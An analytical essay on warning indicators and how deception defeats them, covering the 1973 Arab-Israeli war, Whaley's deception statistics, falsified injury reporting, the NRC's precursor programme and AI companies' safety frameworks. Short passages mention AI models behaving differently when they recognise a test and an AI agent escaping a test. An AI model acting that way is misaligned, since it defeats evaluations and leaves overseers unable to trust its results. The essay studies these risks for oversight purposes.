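Each countermeasure changes a sign's likelihood ratio in a different way. Concealment makes watchers see the sign less often before an attack. Conditioning makes them see it more often when no attack is coming, because the opponent repeats a harmless version until it looks normal. Flooding constantly mixes false reports with true ones, which brings the two frequencies closer together. Fabrication plants evidence of something that has not happened, either to alarm defenders and draw them to the wrong place or to reassure them and keep them from preparing.

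The table shows how much damage each countermeasure can do, using the ten independent signs from the plant. The event is now an attack, again with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 per year. For each countermeasure, the table gives what watchers would typically see before an attack and the probability of attack they should then assign if they know which countermeasure the opponent is using.

| Countermeasure | Each sign seen before an attack | Each sign seen in other years | Likelihood ratio | Typical number of signs before an attack | Probability of attack |
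|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6 | 65% |
| Concealment: half the true signs hidden | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Conditioning: harmless repetition | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Flooding: false reports of a third of the absent signs | 73% | 40% | 1.8 | 7 | 0.6% |

When half the signs are hidden, an analyst who sees three signs and allows for the hiding estimates a 0.5% chance of attack, which is mildly worrying because it is about five times the base rate. An analyst who doesn't allow for it gets 0.07%, which is below the base rate and so seems reassuring. The hiding also makes an alarm set to sound at five signs miss 85 attacks in 100 instead of 17. But when five signs are visible, allowing for hiding lowers the estimate from 12% to about 6.5%, because an attacker who hides well would seldom let five signs show.

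Conditioning is harder to correct for. If each sign appears in 40% of ordinary years, the correct probability of an attack is only 0.2% after six signs and at most 5.5% after all ten. The five-sign alarm would sound in 37% of years without an attack. Even an analyst who reasons perfectly will then discount signs that precede a real attack, as the opponent wants. The only remedy is to find other signs, or details that distinguish harmless versions of the current signs from dangerous ones.

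Analysts can in principle undo flooding by checking the reports and discarding the false ones, but in a crisis they are tired and have little time to check. Grabo thinks most accounts of the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 neglect how badly a mass of spurious and contradictory reports confused the picture that autumn. She doubts that China planted most of them. They probably came from "paper mills", people in the Far East who made up intelligence reports to sell. False reports can therefore help protect an attacker even when the attacker didn't plant them.

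Faking a sign can reverse what it indicates as well as change its strength. Suppose a government sends its reservists home in 20% of the years in which it goes on to attack and 80% of the years in which it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, so seeing reservists go home lowers the odds of an attack. If every attacker stages this, the ratio becomes 1.00 / 0.80, or 1.25, and the same sight should raise the odds slightly. An analyst who still uses the old ratio will divide the odds by 4 and end up with one-fifth of the correct figure.

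### The 1973 Arab-Israeli war

At about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel's main fighting force consisted of reservists. Israel had planned on 24 to 48 hours' warning from its intelligence services to mobilise them, but it got about ten hours.

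Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, particularly air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the Concept". Intelligence officers did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976. In April 1973 the army's chief of staff said he did not expect a war before the middle of 1977.

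The assumption was reasonable if Egypt wanted to reconquer all of Sinai. But in October 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a more limited war to seize a strip about eight to twelve kilometres wide along the east bank of the canal. Anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank weapons would allow Egyptian troops to hold it without first destroying Israel's air force. Sadat also ordered a study of how Israelis thought about their security. The Egyptians did not need spies for this, since Israeli leaders explained their views in newspaper interviews and gave many more as an election approached.

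Egyptian officials then fed the press stories that supported what the Israelis already believed. Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, and the stories described an army that could no longer maintain its equipment. In March 1973 an Israeli newspaper quoted an American correspondent in Cairo who had heard from Egyptian sources that renewing the war would be suicidal. Other stories described quarrels between Egypt and Syria, or plans to win Sinai back by cutting oil supplies to America. Some of this was true, or had been. The Egyptian army was in a bad state in the months after the advisers left, but the stories of its weakness continued after it had recovered.

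By then the Israelis had also heard many threats. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* recounts that Sadat called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but did not attack that year, and made more threats in 1972. In December 1972, and more seriously in April and May 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to start a war and was concentrating artillery and bridging equipment near the canal. That spring the Israeli army went on high alert, began mobilising reserves, set up a new armoured division and moved emergency stores closer to the front. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was very unlikely, and when no war came his reputation rose.

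It is still unclear whether Egypt meant to attack that May. If it did, and the alert deterred Sadat, the warning was correct and Zeira was wrong, but Israelis drew the opposite lesson. Similarly, a German officer warned the Dutch of each attack that Hitler planned and then postponed in 1939 and 1940.

Since 1968 the Egyptian army had held large exercises every spring and autumn. It used the one scheduled for October 1–7, 1973, as cover for its attack against the Israelis. The Israelis knew the exercise's outline, which matched earlier ones. Its declared goal of conquering all of Sinai in seven days was so far beyond Egypt's abilities that it looked like a training scenario. Over several weeks, Egyptian convoys had carried bridging equipment to the Suez Canal and driven back west, leaving part of their loads hidden near the water.

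| What the Israelis saw | How they explained it |
|---|---|
| Troops and war materials massing near the canal | The usual autumn exercise |
| Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on September 27 | The exercise, an explanation that seemed confirmed when many of them went home on October 4 |
| The Syrian army in position for war | Defence, or a limited attack lasting about a day |
| A speech by Sadat on September 27 | A sign that war was not imminent |

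Egypt also kept up an appearance of routine. Units drew up lists of soldiers who wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca and sent them over open channels for the Israelis to hear. Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could watch Egyptian soldiers fishing and swimming in the canal without helmets or weapons. Most of these soldiers weren't pretending, since even division commanders learned the date only on October 3, and brigade and battalion commanders on October 5. The foreign minister was abroad when the war began and knew nothing of the deception, so he could negotiate sincerely with the Americans about a settlement.

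On October 4 and 5 the Soviet Union began flying the families of its remaining personnel out of Egypt and Syria, which did not fit the explanation that Egypt was holding an exercise. The Israeli army started to prepare on October 5, but Zeira still rated the probability of war as low. The assessment changed only early on October 6, after an Egyptian informant told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Egypt held its strip of Sinai until the end of the war, but Syria had lost all its gains by October 10.

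### Was the working assumption to blame?

The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, severely criticised the Concept. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the standard explanation to this commission and asks whether that explanation is itself a faulty assumption. The Hebrew term, *konzepzia*, once meant only a set of connected working assumptions. It is now such an insult that no Israeli intelligence officer would admit to having one, although nobody can plan without such assumptions.

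That is a fair point, since analysts with no assumptions would have no base rate. The Concept acted as a very low one. Suppose the evidence in early October, taken together, was 50 times as likely if Egypt was about to attack as if it was not. An analyst who began at 1 in 1,000 would reach about 5%, and one who began at 1 in 20 would reach 72%. They could agree about every report and still give opposite advice. So the Israelis probably erred less by having an assumption than by holding it so firmly after the Egyptian aim behind it had changed, and by using it to interpret each sign before adding the signs up. An analyst who explains away every sign because war is unlikely counts the low base rate against each sign separately, when it should count only once.

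The Israelis might also have recognised Egypt's tricks in 1973. Grabo notes that before attacking Egypt on June 5, 1967, Israel gave several thousand soldiers weekend leave and announced that its cabinet was discussing routine matters. Soviet forces had used supposed exercises to cover the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, only five years before Egypt did much the same.

### How often deception works

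Egypt's success fits the main finding of Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which examined surprise and deception in wars from 1914 to 1968. Whaley looked for every large operation that opened a war, campaign or major battle with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. He found 68 and could include 67 in his main analysis.

| | Surprise achieved | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception used | 49 | 7 |
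| No deception | 11 | Not counted |

Surprise followed deception in 49 of 56 cases. Whaley concluded that the deceiver nearly always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception. The British repeatedly deceived Germany in the Second World War, yet they kept expecting a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had called it off. Old tricks worked as well as new ones. Whaley explains that the victim does not have to believe anything very precise. Even a crude fake creates a second possibility, and the defender must then divide his forces or gamble. The best deception goes further and aims to "make the enemy quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

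Seven in eight is probably too high an estimate of how often deception works. A case could enter the collection only if somebody had recorded the surprise or the deception, and historians have more reason to write about a trick that worked than about one that nobody on the other side noticed. The table also has no cases with neither surprise nor deception, so it can't show how often surprise would have happened without deception. Whaley partly filled this gap with 47 smaller operations and 53 battles known to have involved neither. Over all 167 cases, surprise followed in 88% of the operations with deception and 36% of those without. But the 36% depends on how many ordinary battles he chose to add. Another hundred would have lowered it and made deception look more effective.

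A more recent study gives a better idea of how unusual his cases are. Earlier estimates put deception in more than 80% of military operations. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30% to 53% of them. These figures cover attempts at deception and don't show how often they succeeded.

Surprise clearly helped attackers. In Whaley's battles, excluding the most extreme results, attackers who achieved surprise with the help of deception inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered. Those who achieved surprise without deception inflicted 2.0, and those who used neither inflicted 1.1. Some of the difference may be due to better generals, who are presumably more likely both to plan a deception and to fight well afterwards.

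Whaley's figures only modestly support the idea that attackers usually achieve surprise by raising false alarms first. False alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises and three of 61 attacks that surprised nobody. The difference is in the expected direction, but five out of six surprises happened without an earlier false alarm. In at least five of the 17, some of the early warnings had been accurate, but the attacker had postponed. Of the operations in the collection that had a set date, nearly 44% started late. A watcher who stops trusting a source because the predicted day has passed will therefore often discard a good source.

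### Gaming the figures without an enemy

People inside an organisation can distort its indicators without meaning any harm. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

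Bonuses for low injury rates can encourage people to hide injuries. In 2013 a federal judge in Tennessee sent a safety manager to prison for six and a half years after a jury found that he had falsified injury figures. He had worked for a contractor at three nuclear power stations owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. More than 80 injuries, including broken bones, had not been properly recorded, and the contractor had collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses. Fear can also keep injuries out of the records without anyone planning a fraud. In 2011 a review by Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that the company running the national rail network and its contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 injuries over five years. Workers had felt under pressure not to report them.

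Leaving injuries out of the record is concealment, and it affects the likelihood ratio in the same way as an army hiding its tanks does. The other countermeasures also have peaceful counterparts. Staff who sign off an alarm test that nobody ran are fabricating a reassuring sign. Managers who demand a fixed number of near-miss reports each month may get a flood of trivial ones. Alarms that sound all day condition operators to ignore them.

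The comparison is limited because an army wants its attack to happen, whereas a plant's managers do not want an explosion. Bonuses will encourage some real safety work, so a falling injury rate at a company that pays them is ambiguous rather than worthless. One check is to compare minor injuries with serious ones, because a sprained wrist is much easier to leave out of a report than a broken leg. If minor injuries fall by half while serious ones stay level, the most likely explanation is that people are reporting fewer of the minor ones. This check would not have helped at Texas City, where even an honestly reported injury rate measured the wrong hazard.

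AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. If an indicator is measured only in tests, a good result is therefore much less reassuring than a bad result is worrying. Suppose a safe model passes a test 98% of the time and a dangerous one, because it recognises the test, passes 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.92, which barely lowers them, while a failure multiplies them by 5.

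### Signs that are costly to fake or impossible to avoid

The most obvious defence is to watch for things the opponent has to do, such as bringing bridges to a canal its army means to cross. Total secrecy seems very rare, since Whaley found at least some fairly specific warning in every case he studied.

Egypt brought the bridges early, under cover of an exercise it held every year. An unavoidable sign is therefore hard to hide, but an opponent may easily get observers used to it by repeating a harmless version, particularly if that version is useful in itself, as exercises are. Steps that an attack calls for and an exercise does not, such as moving foreign families to safety, are better signs, but a careful attacker leaves them until last. The Soviet flights evacuating families began two days before the war, and Israel needed up to two days to mobilise.

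Signs that an opponent can't fake without harming itself are also attractive because, as Whaley points out, governments rarely lie through the channels they depend on. The BBC needed listeners to believe its news, and the Soviet leadership used its newspapers to tell its own officials what the policy was, so a false story would have confused its own side. But Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, let the German press and radio be used in at least two major deceptions, in 1941 and 1942, and one group of Allied analysts was still unsure afterwards whether they had been feints. A channel that is nearly always honest is the best place for an opponent to lie when the occasion is important enough to justify the harm to its own side.

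### Independent channels and missing signs

If an opponent can hide a sign from any one channel half the time, watchers with a single channel will see it before 30% of attacks instead of 60%. A second channel that the opponent must fool separately raises this to 45%, and a third to about 53%. This large gain explains why agencies like to cover the same target with photographs, intercepted messages and human informants.

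The gain disappears if one deception affects every channel. In 1973 the soldiers beside the canal, the messages about the pilgrimage and the conduct of the foreign minister all gave the same false impression, because hardly anyone in Egypt knew the truth. Grabo describes an American operation off Korea in 1952 that went further. Only the most senior commanders knew that the planned landing near Kojo was a bluff, and the officers in charge of the naval bombardment and the aircraft carriers prepared for a real one. A captured officer could have told his interrogators everything he knew and still misled them.

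Watchers can also treat the absence of a normal signal as a warning sign. Suppose they hear an army unit's routine radio traffic in 95% of ordinary weeks but in only 70% of the weeks before an attack. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.05, or 6, the same as the disabled alarm. An opponent who knows this will leave a few radio operators behind to keep up the usual traffic while the unit moves under radio silence, a trick on Grabo's list of standard ruses. The silence may also have an unrelated cause, such as a faulty receiver.

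Grabo advises analysts to be most suspicious when a government speaks softly while building up its forces, as Egypt did in the summer of 1973. Detecting deception is useful even if the real plan remains unclear, because people seldom deceive without a reason.

Whaley also suggests that analysts plot the fakes they identify, such as dummy tanks or a false airfield, on a separate map, which seems to require little extra work. Analysts usually strike fakes off the map and report only the real objects, and he found no case in which they had mapped the fakes separately. The position of the fakes shows where the opponent wants attention to go, and so perhaps where the attack will not come. But an opponent who expects this can plant clumsy fakes for analysts to find.

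### Should the list be secret?

An opponent who knows which signs the watchers are looking for can concentrate on hiding or faking those. Israeli leaders gave Egypt most of what it needed to do this when they explained in interviews why there would be no war. This is a strong argument for keeping both the list of signs and the assumptions behind it secret.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders who have never seen the list cannot report the signs on it or point out its mistakes. An ordinary British newspaper reader could have corrected the KGB's entry on the price of donated blood. A capable opponent can still guess much of a secret list by working out what its own army would have to do.

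People who know which indicators are being watched may fix the underlying problem or just hide the signs. A plant manager who learns that inspectors will look at relief valves may repair them, which makes the plant safer. A general who learns that the enemy is watching his fuel depots will camouflage them, which makes his attack no less likely. It therefore makes most sense to publish indicators that are themselves causes of the failure and to keep secret those that are only symptoms. Many indicators are both, and a manager who can either repair a valve or falsify its test record may choose whichever is cheaper.

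Regulators can get some of the benefit of each approach by publishing the whole list and choosing at random what to check. If managers have falsified two of ten test records and an inspector re-tests three of the ten items without notice, the inspector has a 53% chance of catching at least one falsified record. However, seven items go unchecked on each visit, and random checks work only where the inspector has a right to enter. A foreign army will not grant that right.

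### Seeing deception everywhere

Analysts who know how well deception works may start to see it where there is none. The CIA locked up the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko for more than three years in the 1960s because some of its officers believed that Moscow had sent him to mislead them. The agency later accepted him as genuine. The KGB made the same mistake in Operation RYAN when it suspected that military exercises were cover for an attack.

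Grabo sensibly recommends expecting deception when an opponent is mobilising and has a great deal at stake. But the likelihood ratio limits this suspicion, because a sign and its absence cannot both be evidence of an attack. If seeing reservists go home makes an attack more likely, then seeing them stay must make it less likely.

An analyst who believes that every attacker stages a demobilisation must also believe that reservists staying in uniform would prove no attack was coming, which hardly anyone would accept. If instead only half of the attackers who would otherwise have kept their reservists stage a demobilisation, reservists go home before 60% of attacks and in 80% of other years, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. They stay in uniform before 40% of attacks and in 20% of other years, a ratio of 2. Seeing them leave is then still slightly reassuring, but nobody should cancel an alert because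 of it.

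## Keeping a list of indicators sound over time

Indicators also lose value even when nobody is trying to undermine them. Patton admitted in 1959 that American lists often became obsolete quickly, and the same is true of any list that people never revise. To keep a list sound, people need to review the latest evidence often and the indicators themselves less often.

### Why lists decay

New technology can weaken an indicator, as activity at Soviet airfields became a poorer guide to an attack once the Soviets had missiles. Tests of AI ability go out of date faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

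Changes in normal behaviour also alter an indicator's likelihood ratio. Suppose the plant in the earlier example installs a more sensitive alarm, and operators silence it so often that it is off in 30% of normal years instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio of a disabled alarm falls from 6 to 2, and an engineer who still uses 6 will overstate the odds of failure threefold. If the alarm is always off, the indicator is saturated and its ratio is 1, as with the Institute for Security and Technology's seven AI indicators.

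Preventing failures can also make a list look less accurate than it is. The plant's five-sign alarm detects 83 failures in 100, and 34% of its alarms are correct. Suppose managers shut the plant after every alarm and so prevent four in five of the failures it detects. Only 17 failures will then follow an alarm, and the share of alarms that seem correct will drop to 7%. Half of the 34 failures that still happen will come without warning. Anyone who judged the list by these records might abandon it. Reviewers therefore need to know what engineers found during each shutdown, although the managers who ordered it have a reason to claim that any fault would have caused a catastrophic failure.

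### Reviewing the evidence every week

In the 1950s the American Watch Committee brought together senior officers from the main intelligence agencies. It normally met weekly, and in a crisis it might meet daily. A staff of 25 at the National Indications Center prepared the meetings, and one officer was on duty there at all hours.

The committee worked on a weekly cycle. Staff screened reports from Friday until Monday noon and sent out a draft agenda that afternoon. On Tuesday each agency held its own meeting to select evidence. The committee met for two to three hours on Wednesday morning and wrote its conclusions during the meeting. That afternoon its members cleared them with the board that oversaw American intelligence. Analysts checked the supporting report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday.

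Patton called the procedure "complex, sometimes ponderous and time-consuming", but thought it worthwhile because officers who argued over minor questions every week could agree quickly on an urgent one. The committee sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called to meet. He also believed that joint discussion reduced the number of scares caused by hasty reactions to reports. That is plausible, but he was describing a system he worked in and gave no figures.

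A fixed schedule also helps with evidence that nobody has read yet. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports to Congress on "abnormal occurrences" involving radioactive material. An event at a medical imaging company in Massachusetts took place in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, but the contractor running the NRC's database did not notice until January 28, 2026 that it met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence. Staff now plan more frequent reviews.

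Reading reports more often does not fix an indicator whose meaning has changed. Patton's weekly schedule included no time for revising the lists.

### Reviewing the list itself

Reviewers can only judge an indicator if they know why somebody chose it. A record for the disabled alarm might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The overfill alarm is off for more than an hour while the process is running |
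| Rationale | Without it, operators may not notice that a vessel is too full |
| Source | The shift log |
| Baseline | Present in 10% of normal plant-years |
| Likelihood ratio | 6, from engineers' judgment |
| Expiry | In two years, or as soon as the plant replaces its alarms |

An indicator's rationale is an assumption of the kind Leveson wants engineers to monitor, and the indicator should be removed when its rationale no longer holds. The expiry date prompts someone to check this. Until someone has checked, an expired indicator should stay on the list, marked as expired, because otherwise a good indicator could be lost through neglect. In a fast-moving field, an event may be a better trigger for review than a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking forecasts when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when they have largely automated more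 than half of AI research. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if such abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

The baseline is the easiest entry to check. Across 100 similar plants, reviewers should find the alarm switched off at about ten in a normal year, give or take three. If they find it switched off at 20, normal behaviour has almost certainly changed. Reviewers would need a century of records from a single plant to reach the same conclusion, so companies have a good reason to pool their data.

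Next, reviewers test the indicator on past failures and quiet periods, preferably ones that weren't used to choose it. Indicators of currency crises lost much of their apparent value when economists tried them on new data. Removing the outcome from each file before anyone scores it also helps, because people who know that a plant exploded will find signs of trouble in its records. The reviewers count how often the indicator appeared before a failure, how often it appeared and no failure followed, and how many failures happened without it.

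They can then keep the indicator, retire it, split it or replace it. Splitting is worthwhile when one sign covers two different situations. Suppose that, in the log, the alarm was off only for scheduled tests in 12% of failure years and 7% of other years, and off for some other reason in 48% of failure years and 3% of other years. The ratio is 1.7 for scheduled tests and 16 for other reasons, a difference the original indicator hid by combining them. Retired indicators belong in an archive because some become useful again, as Moscow's subway closures might once building work had ended.

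### Repairing a saturated indicator

Suppose open safety waivers are so common at a plant in normal years that their presence gives almost no warning. Reviewers could instead record the number of waivers per safety-critical part, so that the figure does not rise merely because the plant has grown.

| Open waivers per 100 critical parts | Failure years | Other years | Likelihood ratio | Probability of failure |
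|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Up to 4 | 69% | 85% | 0.8 | 0.08% |
| More than 4 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.6% |

A high rate of waivers is now as informative as the disabled alarm used to be, and having none is still reassuring. If the records are too poor to calculate a rate, reviewers could use severity instead, for example by looking for waivers that cover both a safeguard and its backup. Rate and severity are not independent, so reviewers should not multiply their likelihood ratios.

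The new indicator can also saturate. If most plants drift above four waivers per 100 parts, reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold to six. That is correct if the extra waivers are harmless. But if plants everywhere are deteriorating, raising the threshold repeats what NASA's engineers did when they compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted. Reviewers should therefore keep the original threshold on the chart beside the new one, and find out why waivers increased before accepting the higher level as normal.

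### Near misses as evidence

Indicators can only be scored this way against failures, and the plant has one in 1,000 years. Near misses are more common. If there are 50 for every failure, the same 1,000 plant-years supply 50 cases, enough to measure a sign that precedes 60% of them to within about seven percentage points. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that aviation and nuclear power had searched for such events for a relatively long time, and that hospitals and blood banks started later. The method assumes that near misses and disasters have the same causes, which is not always true. At Texas City, for example, a near miss on a ladder would not have helped predict an explosion.

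The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme is probably the most thorough attempt to learn from near misses. In 1978, reviewers of an early study of reactor risk called for more use of operating experience. The NRC set up the programme the next year, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. American law requires plant operators to report certain faults and shutdowns. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

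NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. A contractor first discards about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts either show by a simple argument that the risk was small or use a computer model of the plant. If something such as a power cut disturbed the reactor, they calculate the probability that its core would have been damaged. If equipment was only out of order, they calculate how much this added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event counts as a precursor if this probability, or increase in probability, reaches one in a million, with a higher threshold for some reactor shutdowns, and as a significant precursor if it reaches one in 1,000.

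The analysts also look for faults that overlapped, because two problems that each look minor in the records can be serious together. In one of the NRC's examples, a backup generator is broken for 15 days and the other is in maintenance for seven of them. The analysts calculate the risk for those seven days separately and add it to the risk for the other eight.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Operators submitted 165 reports that year, of which 24 passed the first screening and nine proved to be precursors. Inspectors identified the tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant with no operator report. Two of the ten results were preliminary. One broken generator at Susquehanna was counted twice, once for each reactor, so the ten precursors were not all independent events.

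### How far to trust the precursor figures

The decade to 2024 had 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no significant increase and concluded that plant operators and the NRC were keeping risk under control. That conclusion rests on few events. If the decade were split into two five-year halves, chance would be an unlikely explanation for an increase only if the second half had about 46 precursors and the first 28, a rise of more than 60%. Hunter also notes that failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the highest total on record. The count also gives every precursor equal weight, although two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk.

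Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the programme's methods have changed. Sattison listed so many changes to the screening rules and risk models that he thought it wrong to infer any overall trend from the programme's reports. The NRC now believes that its totals for the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because reviewers then ignored most failures that left a backup working. It also says that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks. Even so, these changes are unlikely to explain the steep fall in the NRC's count of significant precursors, from 40 in the 1970s to 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and only one since, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002.

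The scores also depend on the models, most of which leave out fires and floods inside the plant. Analysts have to assess those separately. Operators usually do not have to report when one of several parts that do the same job fails, so analysts never learn of some overlapping faults.

Ranking events by risk can also hide a pattern. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and in March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted. The NRC puts the chance of core damage in the 1977 event at one in 1,000, and none of the other seven significant precursors that year scored lower. But relief valves of various kinds had stuck open or were slow to close in five significant precursors between 1971 and 1978, the last of them at Three Mile Island itself. Sattison recommends ranking types of precursor by frequency as well as by risk,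 which might have drawn attention to the valves. However, this example is chosen with hindsight, and the precursor programme did not yet exist.

A low count can also weaken the inspections that produce it. In April 2026 the NRC approved changes to its routine inspections after a review that included precursor trends. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the staff had already reduced inspection hours in 2025 by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items. Inspection findings accounted for about half of the decade's precursors. The effect may be small, because most of the 2024 precursors also appeared in operators' own reports, though Waterford's did not. If precursors decline after 2025, the NRC will have to show that inspectors are not simply finding less.

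AI developers could copy the reporting and the screening but not yet the calculation, because nobody has a model to calculate the probability that an AI agent's escape from a test would end in loss of control.

### Exercises

An organisation can also stage the signs in an exercise and see who notices. This tests whether reports reach the right people and whether those people respond in time, which were the weak points at Pearl Harbor and OpenAI. It cannot show that the signs precede real failures. If the people who wrote the list also design the exercise, the list will do well, so somebody else should design it and include dangers that are not on the list.

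Exercises are expensive and easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test reactor security, and the agency's inspectors have staged a mock attack at every operating power reactor every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC decided in April 2026 to phase out the inspections it leads itself. The group objects to losing an independent test.

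### Who should do the reviewing

People inside an organisation know which waivers are trivial and which alarm the operators ignore, but they may have written the list themselves, or may have to pay for a shutdown if an indicator stays on it. Outsiders have less to lose by criticising the list, but they depend on the organisation for access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion did.

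The NRC uses both. A second analyst and a manager check every precursor analysis, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on a preliminary finding, and the NRC publishes the result. In 2025, its inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* examined a related programme. It found that the NRC used past events effectively when inspecting emergency generators, but that it should update its guidance and assess the programme. Staff who run a programme every day can easily neglect to assess it.

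AI companies have written down much less of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria borrowed largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. The companies focus on what their models can do and pay little attention to changes outside the models, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

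| What the policy should provide for | Companies scoring 10% or less | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring changes in risk outside the model | 10 of 12 | Google DeepMind, 50% |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | 9 of 12 | Meta and Cohere, 50% |
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | 6 of 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% |
| Testing models on a fixed schedule | 7 of 12 | Anthropic, 100% |
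| Internal audit | 9 of 12 | Microsoft, 50% |

A capability indicator can stay level while the danger rises, so the gap in the first row is serious. Outside review was more common than internal audit but was often narrow. Anthropic, for example, committed to roughly yearly third-party reviews that would check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

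These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and first for external audit. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores. The scores describe policies as they stood in 2025, so they don't cover the third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.

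### Moving a threshold as it is reached

Regular revision gives people a chance to change a threshold just when it would require them to act. Raising the plant's alarm from five signs to six would give fewer false alarms but miss more failures, and a sensible manager could prefer either rule. If the manager proposes the change on the day the fifth sign appears, the timing is suspicious, even though the argument for the change is as good as it was the day before.

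Something similar may have happened at xAI. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and that the final policy, released in August, no longer contained them. This sequence does not prove a motive, and the draft may have had other faults. But companies often revise their policies without recording what changed and why, so outsiders cannot tell whether a revision fixes a fault or lowers the standard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Such clauses can give one company a reason to lower its standards when another does.

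The simplest protection is to separate the decision to act from the decision to revise. If the rule is to shut the plant down when five signs appear, the managers follow it, and any new threshold applies only from the next review. Someone who does not bear the cost of the shutdown should approve the change, and the published record should give the old rule, the new one and the reason. For a year or so, reviewers can also score events under both rules. This would address Sattison's concern that changing criteria make trends unreadable, because reviewers could see how much of any rise or fall comes from the new rule.

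Some organisations may want to let staff tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after a delay. This guards against staff loosening a threshold to silence a warning. After enough scares, though, it will leave thresholds so tight that the indicators give warnings constantly, so the scheduled review has to consider loosening as seriously as tightening.

A rule against changes during an alarm can do harm if the threshold turns out to be plainly wrong, for instance because a faulty sensor supplied two of the five signs. Managers then need permission to override the alarm. They should record the override with a name and a reason, and leave the threshold unchanged. Reviewers can count overrides, and would notice if they became as routine as NASA's waivers of its launch restriction before the loss of Challenger.
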